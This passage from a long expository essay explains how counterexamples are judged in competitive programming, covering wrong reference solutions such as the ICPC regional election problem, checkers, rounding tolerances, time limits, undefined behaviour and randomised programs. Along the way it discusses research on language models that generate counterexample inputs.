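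Researchers who use old problems often have nobody to ask which inputs are allowed. Wang and colleagues avoided the worst cases by removing problems with missing ranges or unclear requirements from their collection. In less obvious cases, the model that writes the validator has to pick one reading of the problem, and the model that proposes counterexamples may pick another. If the validator is hidden, as in Deng and colleagues' tests, the second model can find a fault that is real under its own reading and still get no credit.

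## When the reference solution may be wrong

Once the validator accepts an input, the verdict depends on the reference solution. Judges treat its output as correct, but the reference may also have a bug. If the target and the reference print different outputs, the run shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

In software testing, the test oracle problem is the lack of a trustworthy source of right answers. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and Elaine Weyuker described the problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). People often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with. One substitute is a second program written separately for the same task. Weyuker and Martin Davis called this a pseudo-oracle. The reference solution in a contest is a pseudo-oracle that the judges have decided to trust.

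A wrong reference can lead to a false counterexample or hide a real one, as the greedy reference for the coin problem did. If the target is also wrong but prints a different answer, the check returns "counterexample", which is correct only by luck.

### A wrong answer at a regional contest

The blog post *A Few Afterthoughts of ECNA 2025* (2025), by a proctor at ICPC's East Central North America regional, describes a problem whose official answers were apparently wrong. The problem, "But I Want to Win", involves a multi-round election. In a question to the judges, a team described the rules as it understood them. In each round, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and tied candidates drop out together. The solver decides how to divide their votes among the remaining candidates. The task is to find the smallest number of rounds in which the solver's own candidate, who starts in second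 place, can get more than half of all votes.

The proctor printed a greedy program that the judges' system had accepted. The program gives all of each eliminated candidate's votes to the solver's candidate and counts one round per elimination. The team asked the judges about an election with six candidates, who have 3, 7, 8, 9, 80 and 100 votes. The solver's candidate has 80 of the 207 votes and needs 104 for a majority.

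| Round | Greedy program: who drops out | Solver's total | Team's plan: who drops out | Solver's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 83 | 3 | 80 |
| 2 | 7 | 90 | 9, 9 and 9 | 107 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 | | |
| 4 | 9 | 107 | | |

The greedy program prints 4. The team's plan needs only two rounds. Instead of taking the first three votes, the team gives two to the candidate with 7 and one to the candidate with 8, so that three candidates have 9 votes each. All three drop out in the second round, and their 27 votes go to the solver's candidate. One round can't be enough because only three votes are available in it, so the right answer is 2.

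Anyone can check this plan without a reference solution, just as they can check that two 3s add up to 6. The same fault appears in much smaller elections. With votes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the greedy program prints 3. But if the single vote from the first round goes to the candidate with 2, two candidates have 3 votes each. They drop out together, and the solver's candidate wins in the second round.

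The proctor's post doesn't include the judges' solution, but there is good indirect evidence that it was wrong. The two top teams from MIT failed the problem badly, while other teams passed on their first attempt. Correct programs would have passed along with the greedy ones if the secret tests had contained no input of this kind, and the greedy programs would have failed if the tests had contained one with the right answer. So if the MIT teams failed because their programs were correct, the judges must have had a wrong answer for at least one test.

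A greedy reference causes both kinds of error on the team's input. When the program under test is correct, it prints 2 and the reference prints 4, so the check wrongly reports a counterexample. When the program under test is greedy, it also prints 4, so the check returns "not a counterexample" for an input that breaks it. A language model that understood the problem perfectly would get no credit for breaking the greedy program, and a model that attacked the correct program would get credit for a false counterexample.

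A wrong reference also rewards competitors for copying its mistake. The proctor had worked out the fault and wondered whether it would be right to knowingly submit an incorrect program that the judges would accept.

The proctor believes that the judges reran the submissions after the contest and accepted almost all of them. Accepting them may have been fairest to the teams, but two programs that print 2 and 4 for the same election can't both be correct. ICPC's *Solutions and Judges' Data for the 2025 East Division Regional Contests* (2025) offers the judges' solutions and secret tests for download, with no mention of an error. Researchers who build a benchmark from such data could easily inherit a mistake that people at the contest already knew about.

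### When a hack breaks a trusted solution

Codeforces postpones the decision in some of these cases by giving the "Unexpected verdict" described earlier. The user Leasier received it for hacks against three different programs and asked whether all three had broken the reference solution. Another user replied that the broken solution wasn't necessarily the judges' own.

The verdict on Leasier's first hack later changed to successful because the target had run out of time. In another Codeforces thread, *What happened??*, users reported that a hack had broken a tester's solution, and that hackers had to wait for the authors to fix their own solution before attacking that problem. The cause there also seems to have been a slow program, not a wrong answer.

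As part of the check, judges can run every solution they trust and ask a person to look when the solutions disagree. This takes little extra work and prevents one faulty solution from deciding the result by itself. It would have helped with the election problem only if at least one of the trusted solutions had not been greedy.

### References that language models write

People who check their own code rarely have a trusted solution. Sinha and colleagues tested models without one in the random-search experiment described earlier. The search stopped at the first input where a model's own slow solution and the target disagreed.

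About 30% of all attempts failed because the slow solution was wrong, far more than succeeded. OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model in the test, broke 8.3% of the faulty programs, but 32% of its attempts failed because its slow solution was wrong. Excluding illegal inputs, about one in five of the disagreements it found was a real counterexample. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking broke 3.7% of the programs, and 28% of its attempts failed because of a wrong slow solution, so about one in nine of its disagreements was real.

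It may seem odd that the simpler program was usually the wrong one, since every target was known to be faulty. The targets were only slightly faulty, though. Half of them had passed at least 17 tests before failing. Suppose that a random input breaks the target with probability p and the slow solution with probability q, and that no input breaks both. Then the chance that the first disagreement is a real counterexample is

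p / (p + q).

If the target fails on one input in 10,000 and the slow solution fails on one in 100, only about 1% of the disagreements between them come from a mistake in the target. The search therefore nearly always stops at a mistake in the slow solution. Sinha and colleagues noticed that many searches ended quickly for this reason.

To reduce this problem, the model could first run its slow solution on the sample inputs in the problem statement, and fix the solution if its outputs differ from the printed answers. It could also keep searching after the first disagreement with the target, and treat the slow solution as probably wrong if the two disagree on many inputs. Neither precaution helps with a mistake that affects only rare inputs.

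Sinha and colleagues also gave three of the models the true solution and asked them only for the generator. The percentages show for how many of the faulty programs each model found a counterexample.

| Model | With its own slow solution | With the true solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0% | 9.9% |

All three models at least doubled their success rates, but they had other advantages besides a correct reference. The true solution was fast, so the search could use full-size inputs, where faults such as numbers too large for their variables are more likely to appear. The models could also read the true solution and compare its method with the target's.

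Even so, the search found no counterexample for at least 84% of the faulty programs. With the true solution, any legal input on which the outputs differed was certain to count as a counterexample. The remaining failures therefore came from the search, because the generators printed illegal inputs or none that exposed the fault.

### Brute force on small inputs

Problem authors also use slow solutions, which are one of their best protections against a wrong reference solution. A brute-force program that tries every possibility can follow the problem statement almost word for word. For the election problem, it would try every way of dividing the votes in each round and record the shortest route to a majority. Problem authors could then compare its answers with those of the fast solution on every small election. They would find a difference by the time they reached votes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

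This works only if the author of the brute-force program doesn't take the same shortcut. Someone who is sure that the solver's candidate should always receive every available vote may leave out other ways of dividing the votes. The two programs would then agree on every election, and the author would feel more confident in a wrong answer.

Small inputs also can't reveal faults that depend on size. A coin program with room for only 5,000 stored results would be right for every small amount and wrong for larger ones. Checking its answer for an amount of 9,999 by trying every combination of coins would take far too long.

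Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of comparison helps when a language model writes everything. Their system, AutoCode, turns an existing Codeforces problem into a new one. The model writes the new statement, a fast reference solution and a brute-force solution. The system then runs both programs on tests that cover the small cases thoroughly. It keeps the problem only if the checker finds the two programs' outputs consistent on every test, although the brute-force solution may time out on the larger ones.

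Zhou and colleagues report that the comparison filtered out 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. If all three figures refer to the same set of problems, 14 out of every 100 started with a wrong reference, and about four of the 73 left after filtering still had one. The filter therefore removed about ten problems with wrong references. It also removed about 17 with correct ones, presumably because the brute-force solution or the checker was wrong.

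This trade-off makes sense for someone who needs thousands of problems and can always generate more, but a contest judge with one good problem should investigate the disagreement instead. The remaining 6% are more worrying because the two programs had agreed on every test that both could finish. The same model wrote both programs and the problem statement, so a shared misunderstanding is an obvious possible cause.

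### Do independent programmers make independent mistakes?

Verhoeff and colleagues advise having several people write reference solutions, partly to avoid shared mistakes. If two solutions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on only one input in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, so their experiment also relied on a reference solution.

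Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of these inputs eight did. If the failures were independent, we would expect only about 130 inputs with multiple failures, given the programs' individual failure rates, so programmers working separately had found the same inputs difficult.

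If two programs fail on the same input, comparing their outputs still reveals an error when their wrong answers differ. They are likely to differ when the answer is a large number, but when the answer is yes or no, two wrong programs always agree, so comparing them can't detect the error.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) offers more encouraging evidence. Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and compared the programs' outputs. When the outputs differed, they suspected the compilers in the minority. They found more than 325 bugs this way and never saw a majority of the compilers agree on a wrong result.

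These findings don't necessarily conflict. A compiler is a huge program, and many of its bugs are small slips that another team has no particular reason to repeat. But a contest problem often has one tempting wrong idea, sometimes because the problem's author put it there as a trap. Many teams independently thought of the greedy method in the election problem, so asking several of them for a second opinion would have given the judges the same wrong answer each time.

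It therefore helps to ask for solutions that use different methods, as well as solutions by different people. For the coin problem, judges could compare the dynamic program with one that finds every amount payable with one coin, then with two, and so on until it reaches the target. Using a different programming language protects against fewer kinds of error. For instance, a sum that overflows a variable in C++ will be correct in Python, but the greedy method is wrong in both.

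### What accepted programs can confirm

An established judging site has thousands of extra solutions to compare. Xu and colleagues rely on them for 5,060 programs on the Universal Online Judge that had full marks and no known fault. There were no earlier hacks of these programs to confirm what the models found, so the researchers used the site's rerun of every accepted program after each successful hack as evidence.

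The accepted programs are useful evidence about whether the reference solution is right when the earlier tests contained nothing like the new input, because those tests could not have rejected programs for handling it correctly.

The method is much weaker if the reference was already wrong on one of the earlier tests. Suppose the site's reference for the election problem was greedy and had produced a wrong answer for one of the standard tests. Correct programs would have failed that test and missed full marks. Nearly all the programs left in the accepted group would be greedy, because they had to match the reference to be accepted. If someone then submitted votes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, almost every accepted program would print 3, as the reference does, so nothing would look unusual.

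When the reference solution may be wrong, the rejected programs are better evidence than the accepted ones. Wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so a group of rejected programs that all print the same answer is worth rechecking, especially if strong competitors wrote them. At the regional contest, the proctor became suspicious because the MIT teams had failed.

### Proving the reference correct

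The reference's author can also prove that it is correct instead of comparing it with other programs. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, can confirm that the code satisfies a precise specification for every allowed input. This would be manageable for the coin problem. The author would specify the correct answer as the smallest number of coins that add up to the amount, then prove that the dynamic program always computes it.

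Yang and colleagues tested compilers including CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its translation steps. They found some errors in parts that the proof didn't cover, but no wrong translations in the proved parts after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had produced wrong translations.

A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so a person still has to decide whether the specification matches the problem statement. For the election problem, a specification that lets the solver divide the votes in any way would expose the error, because nobody could prove the greedy program correct. If the author instead specified that all votes go to the solver's candidate, the proof would succeed and the reference would still print 4.

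The specification is usually shorter than the program and doesn't have to be fast, which makes it easier to review. Judges can also test it on small cases, as they would test a brute-force solution.

When a single input is disputed, the judges only need to check that the reference solution is right on that input. They don't need a general proof, and a hand calculation or a long brute-force run may be enough. This is another reason to prefer small counterexamples.

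### Testing without knowing any answer

Sometimes a tester can't compute the right output for any interesting input but knows how the outputs for two inputs must be related. Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and Siu-Ming Yiu proposed using such relations in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). A standard example is a program that computes sines. The tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but knows it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that prints clearly different values for the two is wrong.

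The coin problem has a useful relation of this kind. Adding a new coin value can never increase the fewest coins needed, because every old payment is still possible. The tester can run the greedy program twice:

- With coins of 1 and 3 and the amount 6, it pays 3+3 and prints 2.
- With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and the same amount, it pays 4+1+1 and prints 3.

The second result is larger, so the relation doesn't hold and at least one output must be wrong. This shows, without a reference solution, that the program doesn't solve the problem, but it narrows the counterexample only to a pair of inputs. If a contest judge accepts hacks one input at a time, a contestant would still have to work out which of the two to submit.

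The relation must be true, and plausible ones can be false. For example, a larger amount can need fewer coins. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the amount 2 needs two coins and the amount 3 needs one. A tester who assumed that larger amounts never need fewer coins would reject a correct program. The transformed input must also be legal. Multiplying the amount and all the coin values by ten doesn't change the minimum number of coins, but it removes the coin worth 1, so the program doesn't have to handle the new input.

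Passing these tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that prints 1 for every input satisfies the relation about adding a coin, since its output never increases. In the election problem, doubling every candidate's votes can't increase the number of rounds, because the solver can double every transfer too. The greedy program passes this test on every election because its output doesn't change. Testers have to think of a relation that the mistake violates, which may be difficult if they haven't thought of the mistake.

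### Comparing programs that nobody has checked

Language models can produce dozens of candidate programs for a problem that has no reference solution. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* trains a model to find inputs that separate such candidates. The model receives the problem and two programs, and can run code before submitting an input generator. The reward is 1 if the generator prints a legal input on which the programs' outputs differ, 0 if the outputs agree, and −1 if the input is illegal or missing.

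The reward doesn't depend on which program is right. If each input has only one correct output, a disagreement is a counterexample to the claim that both programs are correct. It doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. With more programs, the conclusion is a little stronger. If ten programs print four different answers, at least three of those answers are wrong.

The researchers run all the candidate programs on each input and group those that print the same output. Every candidate in the largest group gets one vote, and the researchers choose the candidate with the most votes over all the inputs.

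In one set of experiments, a model wrote 64 candidate programs per problem, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them. The table shows how often the chosen program passed the benchmark's own tests.

| Problems | Random choice | Vote on random inputs | Vote on disagreement-seeking inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

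The better inputs help because correct and incorrect programs print the same thing on most ordinary inputs, where a vote can't tell them apart. But voting still relies on correct programs agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do. If seven of ten candidates for the coin problem are greedy, coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6 will separate the two groups, and the greedy group will win by seven votes to three. If all ten are greedy, the model will find no disagreement on any input, just as it would with ten correct programs.

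The researchers also used agreement to prepare their training problems. Where a problem had no available tests, they ran several supposedly correct solutions on new inputs and kept only those on which a large majority agreed. This removes many doubtful answers, but also some of the best tests. If half the trusted solutions to the election problem were greedy and half were correct, the method would discard the team's input and keep the elections on which the greedy program is right.

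One of their examples shows what it takes to turn a disagreement between programs into a counterexample. The task is to repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list, scoring the difference between them each time. The numbers on either side then become neighbours. The program must print the highest possible total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had both passed the benchmark's tests printed 159 and 167.

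The researchers reach 159 by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 (21 + 61 + 77). This proves that the maximum is at least 159, but it doesn't rule out 167. They blame the second program because its method doesn't properly enforce the rule that the numbers in a pair must be neighbours. That is a good reason to suspect it, but a program with a faulty method can still print the right answer.

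Removing three pairs leaves one number over. The numbers on each side of it must pair up among themselves, so it has to be the first, third, fifth or seventh in the list. Each pair scores its larger number minus its smaller one, so the total can't exceed the sum of the three largest of the other six numbers minus the sum of the three smallest. This limit is 157 if 98 is left over, 99 if 2 is, 122 if 25 is, and 159 if 96 is. The maximum is therefore 159, and the list is a real counterexample to the program that printed 167. A brute-force program could also have confirmed this, since there are only 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 ways to remove the three pairs.

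## Several right answers, time limits and randomness

A correct reference solution can make another correct program look faulty. If the coin problem asks for the coins themselves, the reference may output 3 3 3 for the amount 9, while the target outputs 4 4 1, which is equally good. A check that only compares outputs then wrongly reports a counterexample. *ScaleBox* (2026), which describes a system for testing programs in bulk, lists several optimal paths and small rounding differences among other common causes of this mistake.

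The definition of a counterexample therefore needs a small change. Write S(x) for the set of all acceptable outputs for x. An input x is a counterexample when

H(x) is true and A(x) is not in S(x).

If the reference's output is the only acceptable one, this is the same as A(x) ≠ A*(x). Otherwise, the judges need a checker.

### How a checker decides

S(x) is often too large to list, so the checker tests whether a particular output belongs to it. For the coin problem, it could work like this:

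```
count(output):
    read the number of coins, k
    read k coins and confirm that each is one of the allowed values
    confirm that they add up to the amount
    return k

judges = count(reference output)     if this fails:  "ask the judges"
target = count(target output)        if this fails:  "counterexample"

if target > judges:   "counterexample"
if target = judges:   "not a counterexample"
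if target < judges:   "ask the judges"
```

A Codeforces user called Zlobober recommends this pattern in a tutorial on checkers. Its example problem asks for the heaviest path between two points in a network, where each link has a weight and the path may not visit a point twice. The tutorial first gives a bad checker, which rejects the competitor's path if its total weight differs from that of the judges' path, so a competitor who found a heavier path than the judges would fail. The better version checks both paths with the same code and raises an alarm if the competitor's is heavier.

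This also makes a wrong reference easier to detect. Suppose the judges use a greedy reference, which prints 4 1 1 for the amount 6, and a correct program prints 3 3. The checker confirms that both payments are valid, finds that the correct program used fewer coins, and flags the case for the judges to investigate. If the problem asked only for the number of coins, the checker would have only a 3 and a 2 to compare and couldn't determine which was wrong.

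Any valid payment with fewer coins than the target's proves the target wrong, so the judges can reject its answer even if the reference isn't optimal. Accepting an answer takes more trust, because the judges have to assume that no valid payment uses fewer coins than the reference's.

This only works if the checker validates the program's output carefully. If it doesn't confirm that each coin is on the list, a program can pay 6 with a single coin worth 6, and the checker will report that the competitor found a better answer than the judges. Zlobober also warns about programs that print a negative length for a list, or a position such as −42 that makes the checker crash.

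Most problems don't need a custom checker. Deng and colleagues used a standard comparison for 33 of their 39 USACO problems and wrote checkers for the other six. One of these replays the swaps a program printed and checks the final string. Another simulates the submitted keystrokes and checks whether they produce the required text.

Even the standard comparisons ignore some differences. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker may need to skip extra spaces and line breaks. In its Luxor World Finals notes, ICPC (2024) treats "Yes" and "yes" as the same answer unless the problem requires specific capitalization, but counts "yse" as wrong.

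### When checking is as hard as solving

*Solvita* (2026) has a language model write checkers that never read a reference answer. The checker computes the answer by brute force if a problem has only one right answer, and tests whether the output meets the problem's requirements if it has several. In its instructions to the model, *Solvita* justifies this on the grounds that verifying a solution is far easier than computing it.

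Checking an answer is easier than finding one when a program only has to find something that meets the requirements. For example, adding up three coins is easier than choosing them. But the coin problem also asks for the fewest coins, and the checker can't confirm that an answer uses the fewest without solving the problem or relying on someone else's solution. In the path problem, adding up a path's weights is quick, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that no heavier path exists.

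Some problems have a certificate for the best answer too. Suppose the task is to pair as many workers as possible with jobs they can do, using each worker and each job at most once. If the best answer has 20 pairs, a program can print those pairs along with a list of 20 workers and jobs such that every possible pair includes at least one item on the list. The list proves that no solution has more than 20 pairs, because each pair uses at least one item on it and no item can be used twice. A theorem guarantees that such a list always exists.

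Checking can be difficult even when the answer doesn't have to be optimal. Shi and colleagues, whose system had a language model repair its own checkers, mention high-precision geometry and graph isomorphism as cases that needed a human expert. Two graphs, or networks of points, are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of their points. If a problem asks for a graph isomorphic to a given one, the checker has to find a matching between their points. The problem's author can avoid this search by asking programs to print the matching as well.

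To save time, *ScaleBox* runs a custom checker only when an output differs from the reference output. Identical outputs pass without this check. This is safe when the reference is right, but it can miss an invalid reference output.

### Keeping or dropping these problems

Researchers can also avoid the difficulty by leaving such problems out, as Sinha and colleagues did. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) did the same for TestCase-Eval, their benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems. One of their examples of an excluded problem asks for four sticks that form a symmetrical trapezoid, and any suitable four will do. They also ran ten correct programs on each remaining problem and required identical outputs, which should catch most of the multiple-answer problems that the first filter missed.

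Xu and colleagues kept these problems in UOJ-Bench because the Universal Online Judge already had checkers for them. All nine models they tested did worse at breaking programs for problems with custom checkers than for standard problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke 46% of the programs for standard problems and 28% of those for problems with custom checkers, while GPT-5.2 broke 59% and 54%.

Xu and colleagues explain that the proposer has to find an input on which the target's output differs from every valid answer, not just one. Someone who searched for differences between the target and another program would stop at the amount 9 and submit a useless input. The checkers may not account for the whole gap, since the two groups of problems may differ in other ways. Still, a benchmark without checkers probably makes finding counterexamples look easier than it is.

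### Rounding

When the answer is a real number, correct programs may round it differently. Judges usually accept a small absolute or relative error. If b is the correct answer, a is the program's output and ε is the permitted error, the checker accepts a when

|a − b| ≤ ε × max(1, |b|).

NWERC's *Jury Advice* (2025), written for competitors at the regional contest for north-western Europe, gives an example with an error tolerance of ε = 10^−6. If the correct answer is 0.005, the judges accept anything between 0.004999 and 0.005001. If it is 5,000, they accept anything between 4,999.995 and 5,000.005.

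In practice b comes from the reference solution, which also rounds. Suppose the exact answer is 0.5, the reference is too high by 0.6 × 10^−6, and the target is too low by the same amount. Both are within the tolerance of the exact answer, but they differ by 1.2 × 10^−6, so the checker reports a false counterexample. The judges therefore need a reference much more accurate than the tolerance they announce.

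The checker must also decide what counts as a number. NWERC accepts 17, 17.000000 and 0.17e2 as the same value, and Kattis publishes a grammar for decimal and scientific notation. The grammar does not allow "nan", which programs in many languages print after a calculation such as 0 divided by 0. Every ordinary comparison with nan is false, so a checker that accepted it as a number and rejected an output only if the error was greater than ε would let it pass.

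### Interactive problems

In an interactive problem, the program sends queries to a judging program, the interactor, which replies to each one. For example, the task might be to find a hidden number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses, where the interactor replies "higher", "lower" or "correct". A program that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on fails if the hidden number is 1,000.

The interactor doesn't have to choose the number in advance. It can always give the reply that leaves more numbers possible, as long as its replies never contradict each other. The counterexample is then the whole exchange of queries and replies. If the program makes no random choices, the judges can still turn this exchange into an ordinary input by picking any number that fits all the replies and using it as the hidden number from the start. The program will then make the same queries and fail in the same way.

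NWERC warns that verdicts for incorrect programs on interactive problems may vary between runs. A program that both prints something wrong and crashes may be judged as either a wrong answer or a crash. A program that doesn't send its question can leave both itself and the judge program waiting until time runs out. In UOJ-Bench, Xu and colleagues left out formats in which a hack can't be a fixed input.

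### A time limit on one machine

One slow run refutes the claim that a program finishes within two seconds on a particular machine for every allowed input, just as one wrong output refutes a claim that a program's outputs are always correct. The judges only have to specify what they measure. NWERC's limit applies to the processor time for each input file separately, including time spent reading input. The contest's judging machines are physically identical to the competitors' desktops, so teams can test their programs under the same conditions.

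Timings vary a little between runs, so if a program takes between 1.95 and 2.05 seconds under a 2-second limit, its verdict depends partly on luck. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) *Contest Rules* (2025) make this less likely for good solutions by setting generous limits, such as twice the time the expected solution needs.

Memory limits work in the same way. The coin program that stores one result for every amount needs only 10,001 numbers under the constraints used so far. If the amount could be a billion, it would need about four gigabytes at four bytes per number, and NWERC's limit is 2,048 megabytes. An input with a single coin worth 1 and the largest permitted amount would then make the program exceed the limit.

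The program that Arbiter broke with 200,000 identical cows shows how a program with a time fault can pass official tests. The loop that ran c² times for each group of c identical cows came after the program had solved the main problem, and it only added 0, 1, 2 and so on to a running total.

At a billion steps per second, the loop takes well under a millisecond if all 200,000 cows have different strategies, because each group has one member and the loop runs 200,000 times in total. One group of 40,000 cows takes 1.6 seconds, and one group of 200,000 takes 40 seconds. With a two-second limit, a test with a single large group would expose the fault only if the group had at least about 45,000 cows.

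Deng and colleagues' record of the attempt shows that Arbiter first looked for wrong answers. It ran the program on 2,000 random cases, compared the results with brute force, and found no difference. It then examined the running time and noticed the loop. Before submitting the input with identical cows, it confirmed on a small case that the correct answer was zero, since every game between identical cows is a tie. Comparing outputs would not have revealed this fault, because the program's method was too slow but, as far as anyone found, correct.

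The refutation also depends on the compiler. Clang, a widely used C++ compiler, can replace a loop that only adds up consecutive numbers with the formula for their sum. The same source code might then process the same input almost at once, unless something else in the program prevented that replacement.

Language models are worse at exposing programs that are too slow than programs that give wrong answers. In Yang, Kuang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B, the best model overall, exposed 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of the slow ones. The instructions probably explain part of this gap, because they told models to write out a small input directly instead of submitting a generator. Xu and colleagues allowed generators, but all nine models they tested still did worse on slow programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exposed 48% of the programs with wrong answers and 35% of the slow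 ones.

### Claims about how running time grows

Programmers often describe speed without mentioning a machine. They might say that a program runs in O(n log n), where n is the size of the input. If T(n) is the largest number of steps that the program takes on any input of size n, the claim means that

there are constants C and N such that T(n) ≤ C × n × log n for every n ≥ N.

No finite set of runs can refute this claim, because it doesn't specify C or N. Someone defending it can always choose a C large enough to cover all the runs, or an N above the largest input tried.

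The cow program illustrates this if we ignore the problem's upper limit on the number of cows. The table counts only the steps of the slow loop when all n cows are identical. The last column is the smallest C that fits the run, using base-2 logarithms.

| Cows (n) | Steps (n²) | n log n | Smallest C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 133,000 | 750 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 1.66 million | 6,000 |
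| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 19.9 million | 50,000 |

Each row refutes any claim whose fixed constant is smaller than the value in the row's last column. For instance, "at most 1,000 × n × log n steps for every n above 1" fails at 100,000 cows. The table doesn't refute the original claim, because C = 60,000 fits every row. The growth in the last column is good evidence against the original claim, but a program could behave like this up to a million cows and then switch to a faster method.

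A short argument from the code settles the question. With n identical cows, the loop always runs n² times, so C would have to be at least n / log n for every large n. No constant satisfies this, because n / log n grows without limit. The argument is a proof about an infinite family of inputs rather than a single counterexample.

The real problem allows at most 200,000 cows. If the claim covered only those inputs, it would be trivially true of any program that always stops, because N could be 200,001. Such claims are useful only when they are about how the method behaves on inputs of any size.

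### Programs that never stop

A counterexample to the claim "this program halts on every input" is an input on which the program runs forever. Running the program can prove that it halts on an input, but can never prove that it doesn't, because a program that is still running after an hour or a year may stop a minute later.

For example, a greedy coin program might contain this loop:

```
while amount > 0:
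    c = the largest coin that fits, or 0 if none does
    amount = amount - c
```

With coins of 3 and 4 and the amount 6, the loop takes the 4 and leaves 2. No coin fits, so it subtracts 0 and tries again, forever. We can establish this by reasoning, though not by watching the program run. After one pass with 2 left, the program's memory is exactly as it was before, so the next pass must do the same thing. If the constraints guarantee a coin worth 1, the amount falls by at least 1 on each pass and the loop always ends.

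A tool can detect some endless loops by looking for a repeated state of this kind. It will miss a program that counts upwards forever in ever longer numbers, because the program's memory never returns to an earlier state. Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no method can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts.

Contests don't have to deal with this because a program that runs too long fails anyway. The judging system at DVFU, a university in Vladivostok, lists an inefficient algorithm, an infinite loop and a slow programming language as possible causes of a time-limit verdict. The verdict refutes the claim that the program finishes within the limit, but doesn't show which of the three is responsible.

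### When the same program gives different results

Some programs give different results for the same input by accident. In C and C++, a common cause is undefined behaviour, an operation after which the language allows anything to happen. Suppose a coin program has room for results numbered 0 to 9,999 and the amount is 10,000. The program writes its last result just past the end of that space. Depending on how the compiler arranged the memory, the write might do no harm, overwrite another variable or crash the program.

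A failing run refutes the claim that this compiled program works on this machine. Successful runs don't show that the source code is correct, because another compiler may legitimately turn it into a program that fails. Judges who want a repeatable failure can compile the code with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which is designed to stop the program the first time it accesses memory outside its own.

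Reference solutions can have the same fault. MikeMirzayanov found that the solution he had chosen to generate the correct answers for a Codeforces problem apparently had undefined behaviour. It failed rarely, so it worked well at first.

A program with no undefined behavior can also give different results on different systems. The C++ type `long` is usually 64 bits on Linux but 32 on Windows. A program that stores 100,000 × 100,000 in an unsigned `long` therefore gets 10 billion on Linux and 1,410,065,408 on Windows. This is one reason Shi and colleagues used the same Windows compiler as Codeforces instead of whatever their own machines had.

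### Randomised programs

Other programs are designed to behave differently from run to run. Suppose the input is a list in which one value fills more than half the places, and the task is to print that value. A randomised program can pick a random place, count how often the value there occurs, and print that value if it fills more than half the list. Otherwise it picks again, giving up after seven failed picks.

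Each pick misses with probability below 1/2, so the program fails with probability below (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%. Its author can correctly claim a failure rate below 1% on every allowed input. The stronger claim that the program always finds the value is false, and a single failing run refutes it.

One failure doesn't refute the 1% claim, because that claim allows occasional failures. A tester has to run the program many times on the same input, with new random choices each time, and ask how surprising the number of failures would be if the claim were true. For 100 runs and a failure probability of exactly 1%, the chance of at least k failures is

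1 − the sum of C(100, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(100 − i) for i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 100 runs fail.

| Failures in 100 runs | Chance of at least this many if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

If a typing mistake makes the program stop after four picks instead of seven, then on a list of 101 values, 51 of which are the same, it fails with probability (50/101)^4, or about 6%. Five failures in 100 runs would be strong evidence against the 1% claim, since a program that met it would fail five or more times in at most about one in 300 such tests. This kind of test is never quite conclusive, unlike adding 3 and 3.

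The evidence is weaker if the tester has tried many inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 runs on each, about three inputs would produce five or more failures even if the true failure rate were exactly 1% on every input. The tester can check for this by running the program another 100 times on the worst input. If it fails at least five times again, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

A contest normally runs a program once on each test, which is a poor way to measure how often it fails. A program that fails 1% of the time on every test has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. If it doesn't pass, its author may have been unlucky, but the rejection is fair because the contest required a correct answer on every test.

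### Attacks on fixed random choices

Computers usually produce random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the program that looks for the most common value always uses the same seed, it picks the same seven places in every list of 101 values. An attacker can run the program, note the places, and build a list with less common values there, so the program fails on that list every time.

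This list is a real counterexample to the submitted program, which only looks random, but it doesn't refute the same method with a fresh seed for each run. On this list, seven new random picks have only a 0.7% chance of failing, the same as on any other list with 51 copies of the value. The guarantee holds for any input chosen independently of the random picks, and the attacker broke that condition by choosing the list after seeing the picks.

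The same thing happens with hashes, which programs use to compare long strings quickly. A common method numbers the letters from a = 0, treats them as digits in some base r, and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number M. Two strings with different remainders must be different, but the program also assumes that strings with the same remainder are equal.

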